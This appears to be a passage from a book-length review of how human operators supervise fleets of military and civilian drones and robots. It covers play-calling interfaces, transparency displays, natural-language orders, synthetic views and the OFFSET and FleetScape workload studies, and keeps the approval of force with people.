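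Miller and Parasuraman's interface, Playbook, takes its name from team sports, where a coach calls a play that the players already know and can adjust. The operator can give the software a goal, provide all or part of a plan, or set requirements, prohibitions or priorities. Delegation can also vary in how much the software may do without the operator's approval, how detailed its orders are, and whether it controls one aircraft or several.

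Suppose aircraft 1 in the running example has labelled a vehicle a possible target from almost directly overhead. The vehicle will reach a village in four minutes, and aircraft 1 has to turn for home in three. The operator calls a play named "second look". The software chooses aircraft 3, plans a low approach from the side and predicts that it will arrive in two minutes.

The operator then adds constraints. Aircraft 2 must stay over the eastern road, no aircraft may fly low over the village, and the software may not request an attack until the operator has seen the side view. The direct route for aircraft 3 crosses the village, so the software now predicts that aircraft 3 will take five minutes to arrive, which is too late. It suggests aircraft 4, which can arrive in three and a half minutes, and the operator accepts. A minute later the vehicle stops at a farm, and the operator revises the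 play so that aircraft 4 circles at a distance instead of making one pass. The side view shows that the vehicle is a lorry carrying pipes.

The operator made the important decisions without setting or changing any waypoints. They also obtained new evidence, which they couldn't have done with only an approve button. The second picture is only partly independent of the first, since software or people could misread both, but its side view removes the particular weakness of the overhead view.

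A play can also hide decisions from the operator. If a play called "stop the convoy" included permission to attack each vehicle, a single order would approve several targets that the operator had not examined. The operator therefore still has to authorize force in a separate step, whatever else the play contains, and this matters more as plays become more convenient.

#### Capture the flag

In *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested a simple Playbook in three experiments with a game called RoboFlag. Each participant led a team of up to eight simulated robots and tried to capture the flag of an opposing team of the same size. Depending on the experiment, participants could order automated plays, direct robots by waypoint, or do both.

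In the first experiment, people with the delegation interface won more often and finished sooner when they couldn't predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could switch freely between plays and waypoints, although they reported a slightly higher workload.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces, which differed in how broad an order could be and whether it could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces gave better results with four robots but not with eight. The experiment does not establish why, but choosing how to delegate takes attention, and people with eight robots may have had none left for it. If so, flexibility helps least in the large fleets that delegation is supposed to make possible. Designers might do better to offer a few well-chosen plays for a large fleet and keep the finer controls for when the operator has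 time.

Capture the flag is also an easy test, because players soon see whether a play has worked. RoboFlag players did not have to decide whether a robot belonged to the enemy, either.

#### IMPACT

The US military took play-calling much further in the 2010s with IMPACT (Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies), an experimental control station from which one person could direct a mixed fleet of about a dozen vehicles defending a military base. The term "UxV" covers land and water vehicles as well as aircraft.

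For example, to inspect a gate, the operator selected the type of play and the location by mouse, touch or speech. Planning software then compared the available vehicles and proposed one, along with a route. The operator could accept the proposal, require a different vehicle or sensor, or change what the planner optimised, for example by putting speed ahead of fuel. The station showed the progress of active plays, so the operator could follow one task instead of several separate aircraft.

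With IMPACT, the operator had to check choices made by the planner. An operator who sets waypoints knows why an aircraft is going somewhere, but when the operator calls a play, the planner may reject the nearest aircraft for a reason that doesn't appear on the map. Research connected with the programme therefore examined how much of the planner's reasoning to show.

### Showing the reasons

In the NASA paper *Operator Informational Needs for Multiple Autonomous Small Vehicles*, Trujillo, Fan and colleagues (2015) pointed out that an operator of small UAVs has only the data the vehicles send. The operator may also know little about flying, having been chosen for expertise in searching for lost hikers or delivering parcels. They argued that the display must therefore show what each vehicle is doing and why. They also proposed basing alerts on the mission. A caution, for example, would mean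 that the vehicle can reach its start or end point only by going straight there. They did not test the proposed displays.

Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory had set out a fuller scheme in 2014. It has three levels of transparency, modelled on Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. If the planner in the running example replaces aircraft 3 with aircraft 4, the levels look like this:

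| Transparency level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What the machine is doing or proposing | "Send aircraft 4 to the vehicle" |
| 2 | Why, including the limits it is observing | "Aircraft 3 would have to fly around the village" |
| 3 | What it expects, and how surely | "Arrives in 3 to 4 minutes; cloud may block the view" |

The second level lets the operator spot a bad reason. If the village limit was a precaution for an event that ended an hour ago, the operator can remove it and send aircraft 3 after all. The third level shows when a plan depends on a guess.

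#### Better decisions at no cost?

*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Joseph Mercado and colleagues, 2016) tested these levels with 30 people who directed simulated vehicles in a task based on IMPACT. For each mission, the software offered a preferred plan and an alternative. Each participant completed three blocks of eight missions, one with only the first transparency level, one with the first two, and one with all three, including information about uncertainty.

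The software's preferred plan was wrong in three of the eight missions in each block, so an operator who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time, and one who always rejected it would have been right 37.5% of the time. As transparency increased, operators accepted more of the good plans, rejected more of the bad ones, and trusted the software more. Their workload and response time did not rise, whereas earlier studies had found that transparency increased both.

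The design fits Taylor's argument closely. When the software's plans were wrong, it was because it had not taken account of outside information that the participants had, such as a new intelligence report or the commander's intentions. Participants could see from the software's reasons what it had considered, and so what it had missed. These conditions favour transparency about as strongly as a test can. An operator without outside information would have had less to compare the reasons with. A failure rate of three in eight also keeps people more alert than an error every few weeks would.

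A 2022 review by Koen van de Merwe and colleagues covered 17 experiments on transparency in safety-critical work. Transparency generally seemed to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload when people responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. However, results varied with the task and with how well designers had built the information into the main display.

Vogl and colleagues found the opposite. Transparent displays increased the aviators' workload (η² = 0.35) and made them worse at multitasking and at monitoring the system. Aviators understood the situation and anticipated events better with opaque displays. Showing the machine's reasons did not significantly raise trust either. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by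 default, with explanations available on demand or in selected phases of a mission.

The two experiments asked people to do different things with the explanations. Mercado's participants had to choose between two plans, and the reasons bore directly on the choice. The Army's aviators had to read about the automation's state while busy with four tasks. Vogl and colleagues measured workload, awareness and trust, and did not set out to measure how often people caught bad advice. Their recommendation makes sense for deciding when to hand over a routine task. If it were applied to target approvals, operators would see the reasons only when they asked, and an operator who already trusts the label is unlikely to ask.

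#### Trust or discernment

An explanation can raise overall performance while making the operator worse at catching mistakes. Suppose the software gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and a short explanation makes the operator more inclined to agree:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 72 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 78 |
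| With explanation | 86 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 89 |

In these invented figures, correct decisions rise from 78 to 89 with the explanation, but the operator also accepts seven wrong recommendations instead of four. If each of those leads to an attack on the wrong vehicle, the explanation has done harm that the total number of correct decisions doesn't show.

Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ (d-prime), which estimates how well someone tells two kinds of case apart, regardless of how willing they are to say yes. To calculate it here, they convert the acceptance rates for right and wrong advice to positions on the normal curve and subtract the second from the first. Without the explanation, the rates are 80% and 40%, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. With it, they are 96% and 70%, which gives about 1.2. The explanation therefore makes the operator far more willing to agree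 but only slightly better at telling right advice from wrong.

Experiments outside aviation have had similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people classify reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. The help improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

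Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) give a more hopeful account in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Whether explanations reduced overreliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow and how much participants stood to gain from being right. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the likely benefit, so an explanation helps when it makes checking easier than solving the problem from scratch.

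"Turret detected, 94% confidence" doesn't help the operator check the software's advice, because they still have to examine the vehicle to know whether it has a turret. An arrow pointing to the supposed turret in the picture is more useful, since the operator can look there and see a stack of pipes. Explanations can therefore help people reject bad advice, as they did in Mercado's experiment, when they give people something to check. If they only make the software sound more convincing, they will probably increase trust in it.

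### Showing the limits

Another approach, called ecological interface design, shows operators the limits within which any good plan must fall, so that they can judge a plan without following the software's reasoning. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it for industrial plants, where operators sometimes face faults that nobody foresaw.

Fuel is a simple example. Suppose a patrol aircraft is nine kilometres from base and has enough fuel, after its reserve, for another 21.6 kilometres. It can visit a place and still get home only if

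distance to the place + distance from there to base ≤ 21.6 km

Without wind, the places that meet this condition form an ellipse with the aircraft and the base at its foci. The farthest point directly beyond the aircraft is 6.3 kilometres away, since 6.3 + 6.3 + 9 = 21.6. If a display shades the ellipse on the map and the planner proposes a point eight kilometres farther out, the operator can see at once that the aircraft won't get back. If the planner fails altogether, the ellipse helps the operator choose another destination.

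In *An Ecological Approach to the Supervisory Control of UAV Swarms*, Fuchs, Borst and colleagues (2014) applied the method at Delft University of Technology. They analysed what limits a swarm of small UAVs on a surveillance mission, added displays of those limits to an existing ground station and tested the interface with people in simulation. This was an early user test, so we can't tell from it whether operators with ecological displays reject more bad plans than operators who see the planner's reasons.

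Better evidence comes from air traffic control, although from a simpler display. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes work by Fitri Trapsilawati with 48 people with air traffic control experience. Software advised them how to keep aircraft apart, for instance by telling one to climb. After several blocks of perfect advice, it gave a recommendation that would have sent one of them into the path of a third aircraft. Such a mistake is hard to see on the ordinary radar display, which shows the traffic from above. Half the participants also had a side view showing the aircraft's altitudes.

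The side view helped a little when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong for the first time, people with the side view coped much better. They also answered more questions about the situation correctly. Wickens counts the side view as a form of transparency because it shows the raw data the software uses. It let people see the conflict for themselves but did not explain the advice, so it is closer to an ecological display than to a list of reasons.

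Raw data help only if they are correct. In another experiment that Wickens describes, people moved a simulated robot arm past obstacles. Some steered the arm along an orange line to the target, while others let an autopilot follow the line. On the seventh trial, wrong coordinates led the line into a table, and a separate warning of nearby hazards also failed. People who steered along the line did almost as well as people without any automation, but those using the autopilot did much worse.

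The software drew the orange line from the same wrong coordinates, so only the camera views could reveal the mistake. Similarly, a fuel ellipse drawn from a faulty gauge will agree with a route planned from that gauge. An operator needs at least one display that does not depend on the software's inputs, and some reason to look at it. In the robot-arm experiment, steering seems to have given operators that reason.

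### Orders in ordinary language

Most of these designs concern the information the operator receives from the machine, but orders to the machine can also go wrong. Saget and colleagues noted that one spoken order might replace more than 20 manual actions, but that natural language brings two kinds of failure. The machine may be unable to interpret the order (a non-understanding), or it may interpret the order wrongly without detecting the error (a misunderstanding).

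A non-understanding is often harmless because the machine can ask what the operator meant. Saget and colleagues even saw benefits in such exchanges, which show each side how well the other has understood. They described the interface as a bridge between two languages. If the operator said "send two aircraft to the north zone", the interface would have to identify the aircraft and the zone, turn the order into commands the vehicles accept, and ask for anything missing.

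Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have made it much easier to build systems that turn ordinary language into drone commands. In *SwarmGPT* (2025), Martin Schuck and colleagues describe a system that turns typed instructions into drone displays set to music. A language model designs the choreography, and separate software makes the smallest changes needed to prevent collisions and keep the drones within their physical limits. The team flew up to 20 real drones and simulated up to 200. Non-experts could refine a performance by describing what they wanted.

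That division of labour is sensible, but a safety filter can't check whether a flight plan matches what the user wanted. It can detect that two drones would collide, but not that the user wanted a circle around the singer and got one around the drummer, because both are safe to fly. An armed force could likewise check every order for collisions, fuel and forbidden areas and still send an aircraft to the wrong valley.

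Language models will probably also turn some harmless non-understandings into misunderstandings, unless their designers make them ask about doubtful cases. An older system that listened for keywords often failed to find one and had to ask, but a language model can find a plausible meaning for almost any sentence. For example, "Take the second truck" might mean photograph it, follow it or attack it, and "second" might refer to the order in the convoy or the order of the alerts.

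Even with a low error rate, an interface is likely to misread an order at some point in a long shift. If it misreads one order in 50 and an operator gives 40 orders in a shift, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%. If the operator confirms every order and catches nine misreadings in ten, the chance that at least one goes uncaught falls to about 8%. These figures are invented and assume that errors are independent, which is generous because a system that has confused two villages once may do so again.

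If the system confirms a command by repeating "searching the valley north of the river", the operator hears their own words and agrees, even if the system has picked the wrong river. If it draws the search area on the map and highlights the aircraft it will send, the operator can compare its interpretation with what they meant. Trujillo and colleagues also suggested using the map for input, with the operator touching it to show where a vehicle should land and speaking to give its altitude and arrival time. The operator then doesn't have to describe the place in words. *Meaningful guidance of unmanned aerial vehicles in dynamic environments* notes that researchers are still comparing touchscreens, voice and cursor controls for guiding UAVs from a fighter cockpit.

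As a further safeguard, a designer can restrict the language model to choosing a known play and filling in its blanks, such as the aircraft, the area and the time limit. The operator then checks a short form instead of a free interpretation, and the system can leave blank anything that involves force unless it receives a separate order. This makes the system less flexible, since it can't carry out an order that fits no existing play.

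*Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)* (Leahy and Siu, 2024) points out that people convey goals to an autonomous system twice, first when engineers design it and again when operators use it, so a misreading can begin long before an operator gives an order. If the engineers took "search" to mean covering the most ground and the operator means finding a particular car, the system can carry out the wrong search even if it recognizes every word of the order.

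Saget and colleagues' proposal to let the interface do more of the interpreting in an emergency looks riskier in this light. Operators would have fewer questions to answer when they have the least time, but the interface would guess more when a wrong guess could do the most damage. That may be a reasonable trade-off for a search pattern. For anything that brings a weapon closer to use, the interface should ask the operator, even if answering takes several seconds.

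## Virtual views, from synthetic overlays to headset command of swarms, 2000 to 2026

An operator who checks an order against a search area on a map has to trust both the map and the software's estimate of where each aircraft is. Every computer-generated view requires similar trust. Since about 2000, these views have grown from a few symbols laid over a camera picture into miniature towns that a commander inspects through a headset. They can help operators find things and give orders more quickly, but it is much less clear that they improve judgment, mainly because hardly any of the experiments tested it.

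### Building a view out of data

Synthetic vision is a computer-drawn picture of an aircraft's surroundings. The software starts with a terrain model, which stores the height of the ground and often the shapes of buildings. The aircraft sends telemetry, a stream of measurements that includes its position, tilt and camera direction. The software puts an imaginary camera at the same place in the model, points it the same way and draws the view. It then adds symbols, such as a street name or a flag on a suspect building, by calculating where their coordinates fall on the screen. The operator may see the drawing alone or laid over live video.

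In *Synthetic Vision Technology for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Fox, Abernathy and colleagues trace synthetic vision to the flight simulators of the 1970s. They describe NASA research published in 1984 on HiMAT, an experimental aircraft. A B-52 released it in flight, and a pilot on the ground landed it on a dry lake bed. Pilots tried both its nose camera and a synthetic view that represented the runway with simple triangles and rectangles, and they thought the synthetic view compared well with the camera.

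A synthetic view is free of fog and darkness and can show ground outside the camera's frame. It can also mislead the operator, because stale or wrong data look as sharp on the screen as good data. A mast built after the survey won't appear in the model. If a patrol has moved since it reported its position five minutes ago, its symbol will be in the wrong place. If someone entered the wrong coordinates for a clinic, the flag may mark the building next door.

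Late telemetry causes especially large errors when the camera is turning. Suppose a camera is looking at a vehicle three kilometres away and turning at five degrees a second. Until the next update arrives, the software draws symbols for the direction in which the camera was pointing before. The resulting error on the ground, measured across the line of sight, is roughly

error = distance × tan(angle turned since the last update)

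| Updates per second | Greatest age of the data | Greatest error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 seconds | 530 metres |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | 130 metres |
| 4 | 0.25 seconds | 65 metres |
| 24 | 0.04 seconds | 11 metres |

These figures assume that the data arrive instantly and that the software doesn't predict the camera's movement. A delay in the link would increase the figure in every row.

Researchers at the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) tested update rates from 0.5 to 24 a second. Fox and colleagues, two of whom worked at AFRL, report that operators used symbols on live video for four tasks: finding landmarks around a circling UAV, marking several targets, following a highlighted convoy route and reading text. The symbols seemed useful at nearly every rate, but people generally did better once the rate exceeded two to four updates a second.

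In other experiments, the laboratory shrank the video and surrounded it with synthetic terrain. Operators often compare viewing a UAV's camera feed to looking through a soda straw, and the border helped them see where the camera was pointing. With the more compressed video, the border cut the average time to find and mark a landmark by 60%. Misplaced symbols also did less harm with the border, probably because operators could compare a flag's position with the hills and roads around it. The border thus improved accuracy as well as speed, although finding a known landmark is much easier than identifying a suspicious vehicle.

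#### Vigilant Spirit and refuelling in the air

The laboratory also developed Vigilant Spirit, a control station from which one operator can supervise several UAVs. The Air Force has used it for research and training. Users can modify its source code to suit their needs, and its chief engineer, Greg Feitshans, has said it was meant to be adaptable (AFRL, 2017). Researchers have used it to show operators automated refuelling, in which a UAV flies close behind a tanker to take on fuel.

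According to the Defense Standardization Program, a US military programme for common technical standards, the operator in such flights monitors the UAV's health, stands ready to change its mission and acts as pilot in command, but does not fly it with a stick and rudder. One operator may command several UAVs at once.

To decide whether to let the UAV approach, the operator needs to know how far it is from the tanker and how quickly it is closing. A synthetic view can show this clearly by drawing both aircraft from the side, where there may be no camera. However, its accuracy depends on the position data. If those data put the tanker three metres farther ahead than it is, and the autopilot uses them too, the UAV will fly three metres too close while the display shows a perfect approach. As with the robot arm that followed an orange line into a table, only a separate source, such as a camera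 on the tanker, would reveal the mistake.

### Planning a path with a headset

A headset adds a sense of depth to a synthetic view by showing each eye a slightly different picture. It also tracks the wearer's head and hands, so the wearer can lean in to look at a building and reach out to place a waypoint beside it.

Paterson, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Usability, Efficiency, and Safety of UAV Path Planning*, compared a headset and hand controllers with two ordinary ways of controlling a small drone, a tablet and a pair of joysticks. Twelve people had to send the drone through three hoops at different heights in a laboratory space about three metres across. With the headset or tablet, they set waypoints and software flew the drone. With the joysticks, they steered it directly, although it hovered by itself when they let go. Each person used all three interfaces, in varying order,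 with three runs on each. A crash ended the run.

People took an average of 129 seconds to plan a path on the tablet and 68 seconds with the headset. They crashed almost twice as often with the joysticks as with the tablet or the headset, whose crash rates did not differ significantly. They rated the headset as easier to use than the joysticks, but their ratings of the headset and the tablet did not differ significantly.

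So the safety benefit came from letting software fly the path, and the headset mostly saved time. Paterson and colleagues think the hand controllers contributed more to that saving than the sense of depth did. On the tablet, people had to tap a location and then set the height with a slider, while the controller let them do both in one movement. Depth also had little chance to help, because participants were in the room with the drone and could look at the hoops directly, which a remote operator can't do. A motion-capture system tracked the drone's position throughout, so participants didn't have to cope with bad data.

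### OFFSET: one commander and a hundred robots

The largest trial of headset command came from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme that the US military's research agency, DARPA, began in 2017. DARPA wanted small infantry units to be able to use large groups of air and ground robots in cities. The final exercise was held in November 2021 at a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base on the Kentucky-Tennessee border. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), two teams together brought more than 300 robots and also used simulated vehicles in the same mission.

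The team led by Raytheon BBN, an American research company, recorded its commanders' workload. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) reported the results in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, which opens with the answer "Yes!"

#### The sand table

The team's headset display, the Immersive Interactive Interface (I3), showed the town as a sand table, a miniature model like those officers have long used to plan battles. The commander could turn, enlarge or move the model with a hand controller. A flat map would have hidden much of what the robots needed to inspect, such as the sides of buildings and the different floors inside them.

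Nobody can follow a hundred separate markers, so I3 grouped vehicles carrying out the same tactic, showed them in one colour, and let the commander give the group a single order. A tactic worked much like the plays that Miller and Parasuraman proposed. For example, the commander could select a building and order "Surveil", and software would choose suitable vehicles nearby to inspect it.

I3 also varied the level of detail. Distant vehicles appeared as simple models. When the commander pointed at one, a summary showed its equipment, battery level, current tactic and planned route. The summary also showed whether the vehicle was real or virtual and whether its telemetry was up to date. The commander could hide whole classes of objects. Panels at the commander's sides listed the active tactics and known hazards, and a synthetic voice announced failures.

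The commander usually began by running a plan that the team had prepared. In its first phase, vehicles searched the town for information, and later phases sent them to find and secure an important target. The commander could start each phase but couldn't easily rewrite the plan in the headset, so surprises required new tactics.

#### Frequent but brief overload

The study's two commanders had both helped develop the system and had been on the team since 2017. A chest strap measured their heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded their speech, and a meter recorded the noise in the room. Software used these measurements to estimate workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counted as overload.

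Over twelve shifts the team collected 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 were in the overload range. Adams and colleagues report this as 3.2%, although 377 divided by 12,181 is closer to 3.1%. Each estimate covered five seconds, so overload totaled about 31 minutes in 17 hours.

Those 31 minutes were spread over eight of the twelve shifts, and the longest unbroken spell lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. Julie Adams, who led the workload research, said in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* that commanders crossed the threshold often but only for a few minutes at a time. The spells were short because the work came in bursts, when commanders launched vehicles, sorted out a blockage or gave a series of orders. The vehicles then worked by themselves for several minutes, until their batteries ran low or something stopped them.

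These bursts don't show up in an average over the whole exercise. On 16 November, with important visitors watching, the commander was ordered to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. About 16% of the estimates were in overload during the 35-minute visit, compared with about 5% in the rest of the shift. The highest estimate of the exercise came seven minutes after the start, when the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were stuck above the launch area and why others were coming back.

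The longest spell of overload came the next day, when the communications network kept failing as the commander tried to get orders through to a swarm of just 30 virtual vehicles. The number of vehicles had little to do with it, since the same commander later had more than 100 virtual vehicles at work in that shift and workload stayed mostly in the normal range. The commanders said picking out individual vehicles was one of the hardest parts of the job. They had to do it whenever they couldn't trust the software's choice, for example because it might launch a real drone instead of a virtual one while people were in the launch area.

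Brief overload may be harmless when robots are searching buildings, but it would be more serious under management by exception. If the software gave a commander 30 seconds to veto each action, eight of those periods could run out one after another during an overload lasting four and a quarter minutes.

The 3% figure is uncertain. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload, probably the largest part of the job, using an average value from a model of a different task. The noise meter failed repeatedly, and they filled the gaps with random values based on the readings they had. Some estimates were probably too high. Just before the launch for the visitors, the software estimated a heavy physical workload for the commander, who was barely moving, apparently because stress had raised the commander's heart rate. Four of the twelve shifts used only virtual vehicles,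 and the team ran them from a hotel conference room because of rain.

"One human" also needs qualification. Only the commander gave orders to the swarm, but team members changed batteries, watched for danger in the field and sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue. In the last shift both commanders worked together, each with half of the team's area. One thought this lowered the workload, while the other found it higher because of the extra talking and the need to work out who had caused events near the boundary.

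#### Flying blind in a clear picture

At one point in the exercise, the telemetry fell at least half a minute behind, and the team went on giving orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. A drone moving at five metres a second covers 150 metres in 30 seconds, which can put it on the far side of several buildings in a mock town. The commander in the headset would still have seen a tidy model of the town with every vehicle in it, but the vehicles' positions would have been out of date.

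When the commander pointed at a vehicle, I3 did show whether its telemetry was current, and a display in the corner of the view warned of communication problems. A designer could also draw a circle around each vehicle that grows with the age of its data. After 30 seconds, the circle in this example would have a radius of 150 metres, showing the commander that the vehicle might be anywhere inside it.

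The other OFFSET team had similar problems. Williamson, Taranta and colleagues (2023), in *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces*, describe a tablet on which the main operator drew symbols to give orders, and an augmented-reality headset for a second operator in the field. The headset laid virtual markers over the real town, so its wearer could follow a drone behind a building, but satellite positioning errors put the markers slightly out of place. The software recognised the main operators' gestures well because it had been trained on them, but it often misread other people's. One person drew in the wrong place, and the tactic appeared at their feet.

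The second operator was also useful as a check. In an earlier exercise, the tablet operator drew a boundary meant to follow a ditch. The person wearing the headset could compare the line with the ditch itself and report how accurate it was, which someone who saw only the model could not have done.

#### Tags instead of targets

DARPA put up printed tags around the town so that the robots didn't have to recognise people or weapons. Each tag had a black-and-white pattern that a simple camera program could read, and the pattern stood for a civilian, an enemy fighter or an explosive device. A robot read the pattern, looked it up in a list and sent the result to the commander, whose headset displayed the matching icon.

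Using tags to represent enemies was a sensible way to concentrate on handling large numbers of robots, but it removed the hardest part of an attack decision. A robot could miss or misread a tag, but an enemy tag always meant an enemy, so the commander never had to decide whether a man carrying a long object was a fighter or a civilian. The commander could not easily have checked by video either. In earlier exercises, the team had found live video of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor, the network was slow and vehicles often lost contact.

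Adams and colleagues accept that real recognition software would make more mistakes, and that handling them, or even displaying the software's confidence, might raise the commander's workload. The extra work would probably come during a burst, when the commander would have to examine doubtful targets while also dealing with blocked vehicles and failed orders. The exercise is good evidence that a trained person can launch and direct a swarm of this size, but it provides no evidence about how many wrong targets that person would approve.

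### FleetScape: awareness with 5, 10 and 15 drones

OFFSET's researchers measured the commanders' workload but not how much they knew. Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *FleetScape*, measured both, with a smaller, civilian fleet. FleetScape is another sand table in a headset, but it uses mixed reality, so the wearer can still see the room. It adds a flat map, a written status board and a panel showing the selected drone's camera view.

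Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, each supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting the outside of five buildings. The drones flew themselves, and the pilots could reroute one or fly it by hand. The researchers used SAGAT, the freeze technique, three times in each seven-minute session to ask about the mission and the drones. For example, they asked how many drones were no longer working automatically and how many were likely to stop doing so within the next minute.

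| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points covered by the whole fleet (calculated) | 198 | 382 | 482 |

The pilots' awareness of the drones fell sharply from 5 drones to 10, while their awareness of the mission fell only slightly. They kept a fairly good idea of how the inspection was going but lost track of which drones were in trouble and why. The study's design may explain part of the fall, since listing every stopped drone is harder when there are more of them, and the researchers had made positioning failures more common in larger fleets. But a supervisor of a real fleet would face both difficulties.

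The last row of the table shows why an employer might not notice any of this. The fleet of 15 covered far more of the buildings than the fleet of 5, even though its pilots knew less about their drones. Xu and colleagues connect the lower output per drone at 15 with the pilots' loss of awareness, but the limited number of inspection points is a simpler explanation for at least some of it. The buildings had only 532 points, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than about 35 each.

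The pilots also worked differently with more drones. With five, they had time to improve the plan by moving a drone to a better surface or finishing the small buildings first. With 15, most left the drones alone until an alert arrived. One said that keeping the drones safe became his priority and that he had little capacity left for strategy. Another repeatedly ran through a mental checklist. A third placed waypoints before takeoff to avoid trouble later.

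Supervising 15 drones by handling alerts is reasonable as long as the alerts cover everything that matters. A failing battery triggers an alert, but a mislabeled target or a drone that inspects the wrong building without detecting its error may not. A pilot who looks only at what the software flags depends on it in the way Bainbridge described.

#### The trouble with automatic zooming

In early versions of FleetScape, selecting a drone made the sand table centre on it, turn, zoom in and follow it. This got pilots to the problem quickly, but they complained that they lost the wider view. The final version zooms more gently, centres on the drone and puts a marker above it.

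The complaint makes sense because zooming in on a sand table pushes the other drones off its edge, and FleetScape hides any drones outside the area in view. If the model also rotates, the pilot has to work out again where everything is. The complaint also fits Ruff and Calhoun's finding that people decide better after a gradual change of camera view. I3's designers followed a related rule, mainly to prevent motion sickness, and never changed the view by a very large amount unless the commander asked. A display that helps someone deal with one aircraft should therefore keep the rest of the fleet visible and let the operator decide how far to zoom in.

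FleetScape's pilots also liked having a second source of information. When a drone lost its satellite position, its miniature on the sand table drifted. Pilots used the miniature to see roughly where the drone was and the camera to steer it precisely.

#### What six pilots can establish

With six people, the difference between 0.63 and 0.61 is too small to be meaningful, and even the larger drop is a rough estimate. Xu and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and the short, simulated task. They estimated a fan-out of 10.6 drones but treat it as an upper limit and consider 5 to 10 more realistic. One pilot was comfortable with 5, thought 10 was "pushing it" and would try 15 only in a simulator.

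The study didn't compare FleetScape with a conventional display. Pilots said the sand table helped them understand where the drones were, and most wanted to use it, but they might have scored just as well, or better, with a flat map and the same status board. The study provides evidence about what happens as a fleet grows under one display, but it can't show that the headset is a better way to supervise the fleet.

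### When the fleet changes size

Each FleetScape session had a fixed number of drones, but real fleets change size during a mission. OFFSET's fleets changed constantly because batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and simulated enemies disabled robots soon after launch.

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, examined changes in swarm size in two online studies with 34 people. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones flying in a flock. Partway through, one drone vanished, and at the end they had to name its colour and rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The researchers varied the number of drones between clips and compared results after a change in number with results after no change.

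Compared with when the swarm size had not changed, people tended to rate their workload the same or lower after a small increase and the same or higher after a small decrease. Ten drones therefore felt a little harder after twelve than after eight. Hunt and colleagues think the strain of the larger swarm lingers, while a small increase eases people in. These differences disappeared when the swarm grew or shrank by eight or more drones, and they interpret this as a kind of mental reset.

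Accuracy, by contrast, changed little after small changes in the number of drones, but people were worse at naming the missing drone after large increases and better after large decreases. An operator's rating of how busy they felt could therefore look normal just after a large group of aircraft arrived, even though the operator was missing more. Anyone deciding whether an operator can accept more aircraft should measure what the operator notices as well as asking for that rating.

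Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones in small steps and, where possible, removing them in larger ones. The advice on adding drones looks sound, since it fits both the ratings and the accuracy. It is less certain that lingering strain explains the lag in the ratings. The effects were modest, and people who have just rated one clip may simply choose a similar number for the next, which would produce the same lag. Watching a flock for seven seconds is also very different from supervising a mission, and as the researchers point out, software could usually report a missing drone by itself. They want future studies to use tasks in which people direct the swarm and deal with new problems.

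### Immersion and judgment

These studies measured different things, so a good result on one measure does not imply a good result on another. An operator can have a comfortable workload because they have stopped checking, or can know where every drone is and still approve the wrong target.

| Study | Workload | Awareness | Correctness of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force overlay experiments, in Fox and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only for finding and marking known places |
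| Paterson and colleagues | No, only ease of use | No | Only whether a planned path avoided a crash |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes, estimated from sensors | No | No |
| Williamson and colleagues | No, only users' comments | No, only users' comments | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Yes, by rating | Yes, by freezing the task | No, only the amount of inspection done |
| Hunt and colleagues | Yes, by rating | Only noticing a missing drone | No |

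None of them had people decide whether the software had labelled a doubtful target correctly. In the terms Taylor reported, they tested virtual presence (being there) much more than virtual cognition (help with thinking).

Presence might even make a wrong label more convincing. On a sand table, an enemy icon may be a program's guess from one blurred picture, yet it looks as solid as a nearby building that surveyors measured to within a metre. FleetScape addressed a similar problem by colouring each scanned point on a wall according to how reliable the scan was. A display could do the same for labels, showing an unconfirmed guess as a faint or open icon, with the original picture one click away.

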